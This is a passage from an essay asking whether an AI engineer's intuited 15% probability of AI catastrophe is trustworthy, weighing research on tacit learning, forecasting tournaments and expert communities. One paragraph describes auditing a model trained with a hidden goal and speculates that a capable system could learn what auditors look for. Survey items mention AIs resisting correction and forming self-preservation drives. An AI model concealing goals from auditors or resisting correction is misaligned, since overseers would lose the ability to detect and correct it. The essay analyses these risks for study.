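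Kahneman and Klein conclude that how an intuition feels is not a reliable sign of its accuracy. That would be a problem for the engineer if her unease were her only evidence. They also point out that professionals often have skill at some of their tasks and none at others, and do not notice which tasks are which.

The engineer's judgment about the probability of a catastrophe fails the second condition, because she has never learned how such a judgment turned out. It may also fail the first, because the systems change so quickly that patterns she learned from one generation may not hold in the next. Her 15% could still be right, but her friend has no reason to trust it as an intuition and would need some other reason to trust it.

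### Learning the chance of rain from cards

Psychologists have watched people learn probabilities that they could not explain. In *Probabilistic Classification Learning in Amnesia* (1994), Barbara Knowlton, Larry Squire and Mark Gluck showed people one, two or three cards at a time from a set of four with geometric patterns. People guessed whether the cards meant rain or sunshine and immediately found out if they were right. One card went with sunshine about 75% of the time, another about 57%, and the other two about 43% and 25%.

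Some of the players had amnesia. Over the first 50 trials they improved about as fast as healthy players, from guessing to roughly 65% correct, but they remembered much less about the game afterwards. Over several hundred trials, the healthy players did better. In *A Neostriatal Habit Learning System in Humans* (1996), Knowlton, Squire and Jennifer Mangels reported that people with Parkinson's disease remembered the game well but failed to improve over the early trials. The researchers concluded that people have a system for learning habits that can pick up probabilities without conscious memory of the cases.

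If they were right, the engineer could have learned real probabilities from thousands of transcripts that she has forgotten.

David Lagnado, Ben Newell, Steven Kahan and David Shanks doubted that the learning was so hidden. Earlier researchers had mostly asked players general questions after the game. In *Insight and Strategy in Multiple-Cue Learning* (2006), Lagnado and his colleagues asked healthy players during the game how likely rain was given each card, and how much they were relying on each card. The answers fitted the true probabilities and the players' own choices fairly well. This suggests that healthy people know more about their own judgments than they can recall later, though it does not explain how the amnesic patients learned. Her friend might get further by asking the engineer for a probability after each transcript than by asking her to account for ten years of reading at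 once.

The players' answers to Lagnado are also a rare case of people producing roughly correct numbers from experience. They could do so because every trial ended in rain or sunshine. If the game had included a third outcome, a hurricane, that never came up in 200 trials, the players would have learned that hurricanes are not common. But they would have had a 37% chance of seeing none if the probability of a hurricane were 1 in 200 per trial, and a 98% chance if it were 1 in 10,000. Seeing none therefore favours the smaller figure by a likelihood ratio of less than 3, although the larger figure is 50 times the smaller. The players would also have learned nothing about which cards go with hurricanes.

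A cleverer player might reason that a hurricane is a sort of extreme rain, so the rain cards probably indicate hurricanes too. She could well be right, but she would be relying on a theory about hurricanes that she did not learn from the game.

### Sweating before the bad decks

When the engineer says her number comes from her gut, she may mean it almost literally. In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Antoine Bechara, Hanna Damasio, Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio looked for gut feelings at work in a card game. Players turned over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card from decks A and B won $100 in play money, and every card from C and D won $50. But some cards also carried losses, which were so much larger in A and B that players lost an average of $250 for every ten cards from those decks and gained an average of $250 for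 every ten from C and D.

The experimenters measured how much the players sweated, and stopped the game at intervals to ask them what they thought was going on. Ten healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat before reaching for them, when they could not yet say that anything was wrong. By about the fiftieth card they had a hunch, and by about the eightieth, seven of them could explain the game. The other three never could, but they still chose well. Six patients with damage to a part of the brain behind the forehead never sweated in anticipation, and they kept choosing badly even though three of them worked out which decks were bad.

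Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) challenged the first of these findings in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*. Bechara and his colleagues had asked broad questions, such as what the player knew about the game. Maia and McClelland asked players to rate each deck and estimate what it would win or lose. They found that players who were choosing well could nearly always report enough to justify their choices, and that players' reports were often better than their play. Bechara and his colleagues answered in 2005 that their theory claimed only that bodily signals help people decide, and did not require the knowledge to be unconscious.

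That reply may save the theory, but it weakens the case that gut feelings are a special source of knowledge. If Maia and McClelland are right, people whose gut feelings come from something they have learned can usually say roughly what they learned.

Both sides agree that the players learned from losses. None of them sweated in anticipation until the bad decks had cost them money. In deck B, only one card in every ten carried a loss, of $1,250. If that card could be anywhere among the ten, a player who has drawn five has an even chance of having missed it, in which case she will be $500 ahead and feel very comfortable. Ching-Hung Lin and colleagues (2007) found in *Is Deck B a Disadvantageous Deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* that healthy players tended to go on liking the deck. People who rely on gut feelings learned from experience are therefore likely to be too calm about rare disasters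 until one happens.

The engineer feels uneasy, so her intuition does not come simply from an absence of catastrophes. She may have acquired it from smaller failures or from other people's alarm, and her physical reaction would be the same in either case.

### Pharaohs

The most encouraging results for the engineer come from *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), in which Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked students to predict everyday quantities, such as how long an 18-year-old man would live or how much a film would make in total, given its earnings so far. They compared the typical answer with the best possible prediction, which they calculated from real records.

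A good prediction depends on how the quantity is distributed. Lifespans cluster around an average, so the predicted lifespans for a man of 18 and a man of 39 should be similar. Film takings have no typical value, because most films make little and a few make enormous amounts. The best prediction of a film's total is therefore its takings so far multiplied by some constant. The students' answers followed both patterns closely, although few of them could have described either distribution. Their answers were also close to the best predictions for the length of poems and the terms of members of the US Congress. People seem able to learn the shape of a distribution from ordinary life and apply it to a case they have never met.

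Griffiths and Tenenbaum also asked about something outside ordinary life. If a pharaoh had been ruling for 11 years, how long would he reign altogether? The distribution of reigns that they used has the form

$$p(T) \propto T e^{-T/\beta}$$

where $T$ is the length of a reign and the average reign is $2\beta$. Suppose we come upon the pharaoh at a random point in his reign. The probability of finding him exactly $t$ years in is then proportional to $1/T$ for any reign longer than $t$. Multiplying the two cancels the $T$, which leaves $e^{-T/\beta}$, and the midpoint of that distribution is

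$$t + \beta \ln 2$$

So the right method is to add the same number of years however long the pharaoh has already ruled. The students did this, but they added too many. If the average reign were 20 years, for example, they should have added about 7, while someone who thought it was 36 would add more than 12. The students may have been thinking of more recent kings and queens, who have tended to live longer.

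This is good evidence that untaught judgment can extend to cases a person hasn't met. But the students did know of other monarchs, and they got the scale wrong, which is what the engineer most needs to get right. An error of scale puts the estimate of a pharaoh's reign off by a few years, but it could make a probability 15% instead of 1.5%. Griffiths and Tenenbaum could also find the students' mistake by looking up how long pharaohs reigned, while an unprecedented catastrophe has no such record to check.

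Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei (2008) objected in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?* that the close fit was between the records and the *median* answer of a large group. Their simulations showed that a group could produce such medians even if each member remembered only a couple of films or poems. Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish replied in 2009 with an experiment that fed each person's earlier answers back into later questions, and they found that individuals did know a good deal about the distributions. The reply is persuasive for lifespans and films, but for an unfamiliar quantity it would be rash to assume that one engineer knows what a hundred might know on average.

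### Judging the parts

The engineer can accept all these results and still argue that they set the wrong requirement. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, but she has seen the processes that would produce one. She has watched systems pick up goals that nobody intended, and has often found out afterwards whether she had judged them correctly. Perhaps outcomes did train her judgment, by giving her feedback on separate parts of those processes.

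Engineers estimate some unprecedented risks this way. In 1975 a team under Norman Rasmussen published a study of American nuclear reactors for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. No commercial reactor of the kind they studied had had a core meltdown. But pumps and valves had failed many times, so the team worked out which combinations of failures would lead to a meltdown and multiplied the rates. They estimated about one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. In 1978 reviewers for the Commission could not determine whether such figures were too high or too low, but they judged that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. A year later the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

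Multiplying the rates is right only if the parts fail independently. Suppose that each of two valves is shut by mistake one time in 100. If the mistakes are independent, both valves will be shut one time in 10,000. If a careless maintenance job also shuts both one time in 1,000, the probability is 11 times as high. At Three Mile Island, the valves on both lines of the emergency water supply were shut when the accident began. An expert on valves could miss this risk because it depends on how maintenance crews work.

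For AI, some of the parts do offer a chance to learn. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, did not. If the engineer took part in fifty such exercises, with some models that had a hidden goal and some that had none, she would get the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. Her feeling that a model was hiding something could then have a known error rate, and she could even express it as a probability. That probability would apply to models much like those in the exercises, whose makers had planted the goals, but she might not suspect a far more capable system that had learned what auditors look for.

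Growiec and Prettner's formula shows how far trained judgment about some parts would take her towards the whole. Assume, generously, that her ten years have taught her the chance that an AI's goals conflict with human flourishing, $p_3 = 0.3$, and the chance that an AI with good goals later resists correction, $p_4 = 0.5$. Assume also that transformative AI is certain to arrive, so $p_1 = 1$. Then

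$$p(\text{doom}) = p_2\,[\,0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5\,] = 0.65\, p_2$$

where $p_2$ is the chance that AI takes over the most important decisions. Nobody has ever seen that happen or fail to happen with a system capable of it. If $p_2$ is 2%, the total is 1.3%, and if it is 80%, the total is 52%. Her 15% would require a $p_2$ of about 23%, and she did not learn that from transcripts.

She can better judge how much her estimate should change. Suppose she concludes that a new training method has lowered $p_3$ from 0.3 to 0.1. The bracket falls from 0.65 to 0.55, so the total falls by about 15% of its value, whether it started at 1.3% or at 52%. She could have learned from experience to make that adjustment well, if the later systems are enough like those she has known, but she has had no opportunity to learn what her starting estimate should be.

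## The view that practised forecasters can supply the number

The engineer could get her starting estimate from people who have spent years giving probabilities for elections, coups and oil prices and then finding out how far off they were. They know much less about AI than she does, but she has hardly any practice at turning what she knows into a number. On this view, giving probabilities is a skill in its own right, an example of what Ryle called knowing-how, and people learn it by making forecasts that somebody scores. Once they have it, they can use it on new questions, much as someone who learned to cycle on one street can ride down another.

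### Crashing and keeping score

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner quote Polanyi's bicycle rule at length in *Superforecasting* (2015) and conclude that a rider needs tacit knowledge, "the sort we only get from bruising experience". Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* says the same of forecasters, who need feedback as clear as a cyclist gets when she falls off. It adds that casually reading the news and tossing out probabilities does not count as practice.

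Although the example is Polanyi's, the view owes more to Ryle. A forecaster shows her skill in her results, which other people can measure without knowing how she gets them. Even her coaches may not know what makes her accurate. When someone asked Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, which parts of his training made people more accurate, he said that finding out would take a much larger and more expensive tournament, and that until then he had only hunches.

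The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single forecast it is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the example from Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, a forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry.

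If 60% is what she really believes, she should expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she tries to look bold by saying 90%, her expected score rises to 0.33, and if she plays safe with 50%, it rises to 0.25. So she does best by saying what she believes. The score also rewards knowing things. The forecaster who says 30% every day, in a town where it rains on three days in ten, averages 0.21 despite her perfect calibration, while someone who always knew which days would be wet would score 0. (Tetlock and Gardner use a version that doubles all these figures, so that 2 is the worst possible score.)

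### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament for five teams of researchers. According to Kokotajlo (2019), *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions mostly concerned political events between a month and a year away. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who recruited thousands of volunteers online.

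The project randomly assigned its volunteers to different working conditions, so it could measure what made people more accurate. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that training improved accuracy by about 10%, as did working in teams or prediction markets instead of alone. The training took only about an hour, and Kokotajlo reports that it improved accuracy in all four years. The volunteers were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters.

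Each year the project put its most accurate 2% of volunteers into elite teams and called them superforecasters. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, whereas about 2% would have done so by luck alone. This contradicted some experts the project had consulted, who thought the superforecasters had been lucky and would soon fall back towards the average. Across all volunteers, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites another study, by Mellers and colleagues, which found that the superforecasters' lead persisted over several years.

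Some of that lead may have come from the elite teams, since the superforecasters now worked with other excellent forecasters and knew they had been singled out. Tetlock and colleagues wanted to test how well the superforecasters would have done without the label. The answer matters little to someone who only wants good forecasts.

Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock as saying that the project beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 25 or 30%. The analysts had the kind of undisclosed evidence that an insider at an AI company might claim, and volunteers without it still gave better probabilities. In an earlier study, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics and found that the experts had trouble beating simple statistical models. So a person can know a great deal about a subject and still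 be bad at estimating probabilities, and ten years of work on AI systems would not by themselves have taught the engineer that skill.

### How far the practice reaches

The project's questions differed from hers. The organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Superforecasters therefore got little practice at distinguishing a 0.3% probability from a 3% one, and their scores would have been little evidence of whether they could. The questions also had near deadlines. Kokotajlo says political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty.

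Kokotajlo still thinks the good habits are general, because people who were accurate on some questions tended to be accurate on other, largely unrelated ones. This is a fair argument, since someone who forecasts well about both oil prices and the leadership of Zimbabwe has probably not just memorised facts about either. But oil prices had moved before and leaders had lost power before, so the project could show only that the skill transfers between familiar kinds of event.

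*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), by Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski, Ville Satopää and Kevin Chen, examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change, over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The nuclear result suggests that long-range forecasting is sometimes possible, at least for things that change slowly and have happened before, but it doesn't help the case for practised generalists.

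In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find near-term events that would indicate the distant ones. Despite these problems, Karger and Tetlock held a tournament on the subject that summer.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts, argued in teams, and wrote out their reasons.

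The institute could not pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 it used "reciprocal scoring". Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest earned more. The institute also gave prizes for persuasive reasons. Doing well at reciprocal scoring shows that a participant knows what her colleagues think, which is useful only if what they think depends on the facts.

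Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median probabilities that AI will cause human extinction, which the tournament defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88 people) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
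| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The engineer's 15% is far above all of these, although her "catastrophe" might include events that kill fewer people. The median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts.

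The figures for 2100 in the table differ by a factor of up to 34, and the medians don't show how much individuals within each group disagreed. Other practised forecasters, the users of Metaculus, put extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' median.

The people who gave the low figures in the second and fourth rows were best at predicting other participants' answers, but that may not be a good reason to trust their figures. Hadshar points out that superforecasters got better reciprocal scores because they were better at predicting one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply have known their friends' opinions.

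The experts were an unusual group too. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives the risk from AI high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

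The announcement reports that people who gave high probabilities for disasters from AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Some of them may have learned that the world is more fragile than others suppose. But a probability that reflects someone's general gloom or cheerfulness, like the unease of the inspector who worries about every dam, is weak evidence about AI in particular.

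The form of a question can also change the answer. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff told a reader that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, since the experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. He is probably right, but an effect much smaller than a factor of a million could still be larger than the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

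### Four months of argument

Some participants thought that it would be extremely difficult for an AI to kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places and it would have little reason to bother with them. Others replied that an AI might have to succeed only once. These arguments contain no numbers, so however carefully participants weighed them, they still had to judge how many percentage points each one was worth.

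Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though both had financial reasons to share their best arguments. They think this is easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms their views when events won't soon prove them wrong than if participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future. As support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near one, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

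Participants have suggested more ordinary explanations for the disagreement. One recalled waiting more than a week for teammates' comments, by which time he had forgotten the subject and had to rely on his notes. Another would have preferred talking to exchanging written comments. If they are right, better conversations might have produced more agreement.

A follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute made that less likely. It asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to work through their disagreement together. The worried participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible. Neither group moved far towards the other, and the participants expected the answer to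 one of their best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

So the two sides did not disagree mainly about the next few years. Waiting to see whose short-term forecasts come true is therefore less likely to settle the matter, but the institute has tried it.

### Whether accuracy separated the worried from the calm

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these questions, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. A typical member of the public did about as well as a participant near the bottom 3%.

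AI surprised both groups. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened on MATH, the set of competition problems that had already caught forecasters out in 2022, and on tests of general knowledge and reading:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
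|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same general improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes. If they amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of only between 2 and 4, compared with about 65 if they were independent. Events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 10% chance sometimes happen, and this may have been one of those times.

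On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

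In all these cases superforecasters expected less change than experts did, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. They seem to have learned that most new things arrive late and to apply this lesson to every technology. If one group were simply better at judging technologies, it would be odd for each to be more accurate in a different field. The lesson is a good one in most fields, but nobody knows whether it holds for AI catastrophes, as it did for hydrogen plants, or fails, as it did for mathematics scores.

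The institute also asked whether people who were more accurate on the 38 short-term questions had been more or less worried about the long term. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various risks, including extinction, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This undermines the simplest reason for preferring 0.38% to 3%, that superforecasters are better forecasters. In the tournament they were no better than the experts, and the best individuals in either group did not favour low estimates. It doesn't support the worried participants either. A stronger connection between accuracy and estimates of risk may appear once the questions for 2030 have answers. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's, exists. Superforecasters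 gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen. The no-change rule would also put the chance of human extinction at zero, and its predictions would be correct until extinction happened.

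### The panel of 2026

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, executives, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 the institute asked them to predict AI performance on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set of the problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says that such results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

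The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because that set contained only 15 problems and 33% is five of them. When the panel answered, each of the four best systems had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved two more than that combined total. But the experts were predicting the best score of a single system, and GPT-5.2 reached their figure for 2030 about five years early.

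Something similar happened in the spring of 2026. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the longest software tasks that a system can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. When the institute's survey opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts could still be right, but only if progress slowed sharply for the rest of the year.

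The superforecasters have moved closer to the experts on how important AI will be. In mid-2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the panel rated AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. The superforecasters now also expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect.

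The Good Judgment Project trained people to do this, and it is encouraging to see it on questions about AI. It is less clear how much it would change an estimate of extinction. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The comparison is rough, because the later question did not say that AI had to be the cause.) A superforecaster who had been too sceptical about AI progress could correct that mistake completely and still give an estimate one-sixth of the experts' median.

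On the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%. The disagreement is therefore partly about how soon a catastrophe would follow and partly about whether it would happen at all. No forecast about benchmarks has tested anyone's judgment on the second question.

### What a forecaster can take to a new question

Suppose the engineer hires a superforecaster to help with her estimate. He will probably notice that her figure has no time limit and make her choose one. He will ask how often comparable things have happened and what would make her lower her number. He may point out that she is treating one rumour as three reports. This help is useful whether or not anyone has seen an AI catastrophe, because it concerns how people reason. When Good Judgment Project forecasters recorded which parts of their training they had used, looking for comparable cases was the only part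 clearly associated with greater accuracy.

On his usual questions, a practised forecaster has tacit knowledge as well as the habit of looking for comparable cases. If someone asks him whether a president will lose power within six months, he starts with a low probability, because he has followed many such questions and most of the presidents stayed in power. Like the amnesic card players, he may no longer remember the cases, but he has a sense of how often presidents fall, and he has used his scores to correct it for years. He has no such sense of how often a civilisation survives the arrival of machines more capable than itself.

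He can still choose comparable cases, but they will suggest different numbers. If he thinks of past technologies, he might start at 0.1%. A colleague with an equally good record might think of what happens to species when a more capable one arrives, and start at 5%. Suppose both then study the same evidence about AI and correctly agree that it favours a catastrophe by a likelihood ratio of 3. The first forecaster should move to about 0.3% and the second to about 14%, so only one of them would agree with the engineer, even though neither made a mistake in handling the evidence.

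## The view that a community can know what no member can state

The two forecasters had not learned from being scored which comparison to start from. The engineer might say that people in her field come to agree on such questions without anyone deciding them. Nobody taught her which worries about AI are serious and which are silly, but she picked it up over ten years of working with colleagues, much as a cyclist picks up what drivers will put up with. Her 15% would then reflect a sense of what is plausible that is shared by the people who build AI systems, even if none of them can state the grounds for it.

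Knowledge that a community has but no member can state would be collective tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, which people acquire only by taking part in a society. The view that such knowledge exists is easy to confuse with the claim that the average of many people's guesses is more accurate than most of the guesses.

### Averages and markets

In 1906, visitors to a livestock fair in Plymouth guessed what an ox would weigh once butchered. The statistician Francis Galton collected 787 guesses. The median was 1,207 pounds, and the actual butchered weight was 1,198 pounds. Most of the visitors knew something about oxen, and their errors largely cancelled out.

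Errors cancel only if people don't share them. If each guess typically misses by $\sigma$, and any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ guesses typically misses by

$$\sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

The average of a thousand guesses misses by about 3% of $\sigma$ if their errors are uncorrelated, but by 71% of $\sigma$ if the correlation is 0.5. Adding a million more guessers would hardly reduce the second figure.

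Markets also combine scattered information. In an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek, somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without knowing why the price rose. Nobody knows all the facts behind the price, but somebody knew each one.

Pooling of this kind requires each person to know something, but it does not require a shared practice, and it works better if people have not influenced one another. People can acquire collective tacit knowledge only through such influence, which also tends to make their errors alike. So the ox example is no evidence that the engineer's colleagues jointly know something that none of them could tell her.

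Some methods mix the two. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round study in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. A loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, which is very far from extinction. An expert who moves towards the group between rounds may have learned something from it or may dislike being the odd one out, and the final figures would look the same in either case.

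### Economists who overrule their models

The best case for a community's judgment comes from economic forecasting. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting*, the sociologist Robert Evans (1999) drew on interviews with the Panel of Independent Forecasters, seven economists whom the British government appointed after Britain left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992.

A macroeconomic model is a set of equations, fitted to past data, that link quantities such as incomes, prices and interest rates. Running one takes a good deal of judgment. Suppose the equation for household spending has predicted 1% too much for three quarters in a row. The data do not yet show whether this is a blip or households have become more cautious, so the forecaster has to decide whether to leave the equation alone or subtract 1% from its future predictions. If household spending makes up 60% of the economy, subtracting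 1% could lower a growth forecast from 1.5% to 0.9%.

Evans argued that this judgment determines the forecast, according to Times Higher Education's *Faith fashions economy models* (1994), an early account of his study. He pointed out that different teams produce different forecasts from the same model. The article says the Chancellor of the Exchequer ultimately has to rely on a mixture of faith, fashion and prejudice.

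Economists do at least share fashions. A forecaster learns from other forecasters which of a model's results to disbelieve. If his model predicts growth of 9%, he looks for a mistake, and he knows any colleague would do the same. He also sees their published forecasts and has to explain his own when it is far from theirs.

These adjustments seem to help. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston article, found that four prominent forecasters who adjusted their models were more accurate overall than three unadjusted models, though with important exceptions. When it compared adjusted and unadjusted forecasts from the same models, the adjusted ones were better more often than not. *The state of macroeconomic forecasting* (1999), a review of British and American records, concludes that the evidence "unequivocally favors" using judgment in this way.

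But Evans (1997), in *Soothsaying or Science*, observes that the models are expensive and still appear unable to forecast the economy's ups and downs with any accuracy. Both findings can be true, because an economist's judgment may somewhat improve her forecast for an ordinary year without helping her foresee a recession. That is discouraging for anyone who wants a probability of catastrophe, because recessions are the sharpest breaks most forecasters deal with, and economists have records of many.

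It is also unclear whether the successful judgment is collective. A forecaster may adjust a model because she has read about a strike or a tax change that its equations leave out, and she could state that information in a sentence. To show that the community adds something, researchers would have to compare economists who work among other forecasters with equally able economists who have the same news but work alone. The panel was also hardly one community, since it included Patrick Minford, a monetarist, and Wynne Godley, a Keynesian, who disagreed about how the economy works.

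### Talking like a physicist

Collins and Evans later called the ability to talk fluently about a field without being able to practise it "interactional expertise". A person acquires it by talking with practitioners for a long time. Collins had done this with gravitational-wave physicists, and in 2006 he tested himself. A physicist set seven questions about the field, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine physicists then read both sets of answers. Seven could not tell which were Collins's, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

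Such fluency can include a sense of what is plausible. In the 1990s Joseph Weber, who had built the first gravitational-wave detectors, was still publishing claims to have found the waves. An outsider who read one of his papers would have seen a pioneer's work in a scientific journal. Collins could not have built a detector himself, but he knew from talking to physicists that they had stopped taking these claims seriously. Physicists made the first accepted detection in 2015, from a signal far too weak for Weber's equipment to have picked up.

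A policy adviser who spends years among AI researchers might similarly learn which dangers they take seriously, and roughly how likely they think each one is, without ever having trained a model. But knowing their estimates would not show that the estimates are accurate, as another of Collins and Evans's experiments suggests. They asked colour-blind people to pretend to have normal colour vision in typed conversations, and judges with normal vision mostly failed to identify them. Colour-blind people have spent their lives hearing others talk about colour, so they can say that ripe tomatoes are red. They are right because other people can see the colour. If nobody could, equally fluent talk would be no evidence of what colour tomatoes are.

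### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that found two senses of what is plausible among the experts who answered, whereas the engineer's defence assumes that her community has only one. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 111 answered, and 87 reached the last third of the questions. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% did safety research. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey.

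Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks and can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these clusters "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". The average ratings on four of the statements were:

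| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers' averages come from about ten people at most. The groups differ greatly on whether people could turn off a dangerous AI but very little on whether it would want to survive. Field found the clusters by correlating pairs of answers, so they are patterns of belief, and one person can hold parts of both. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools, at least 14% agreed with both.

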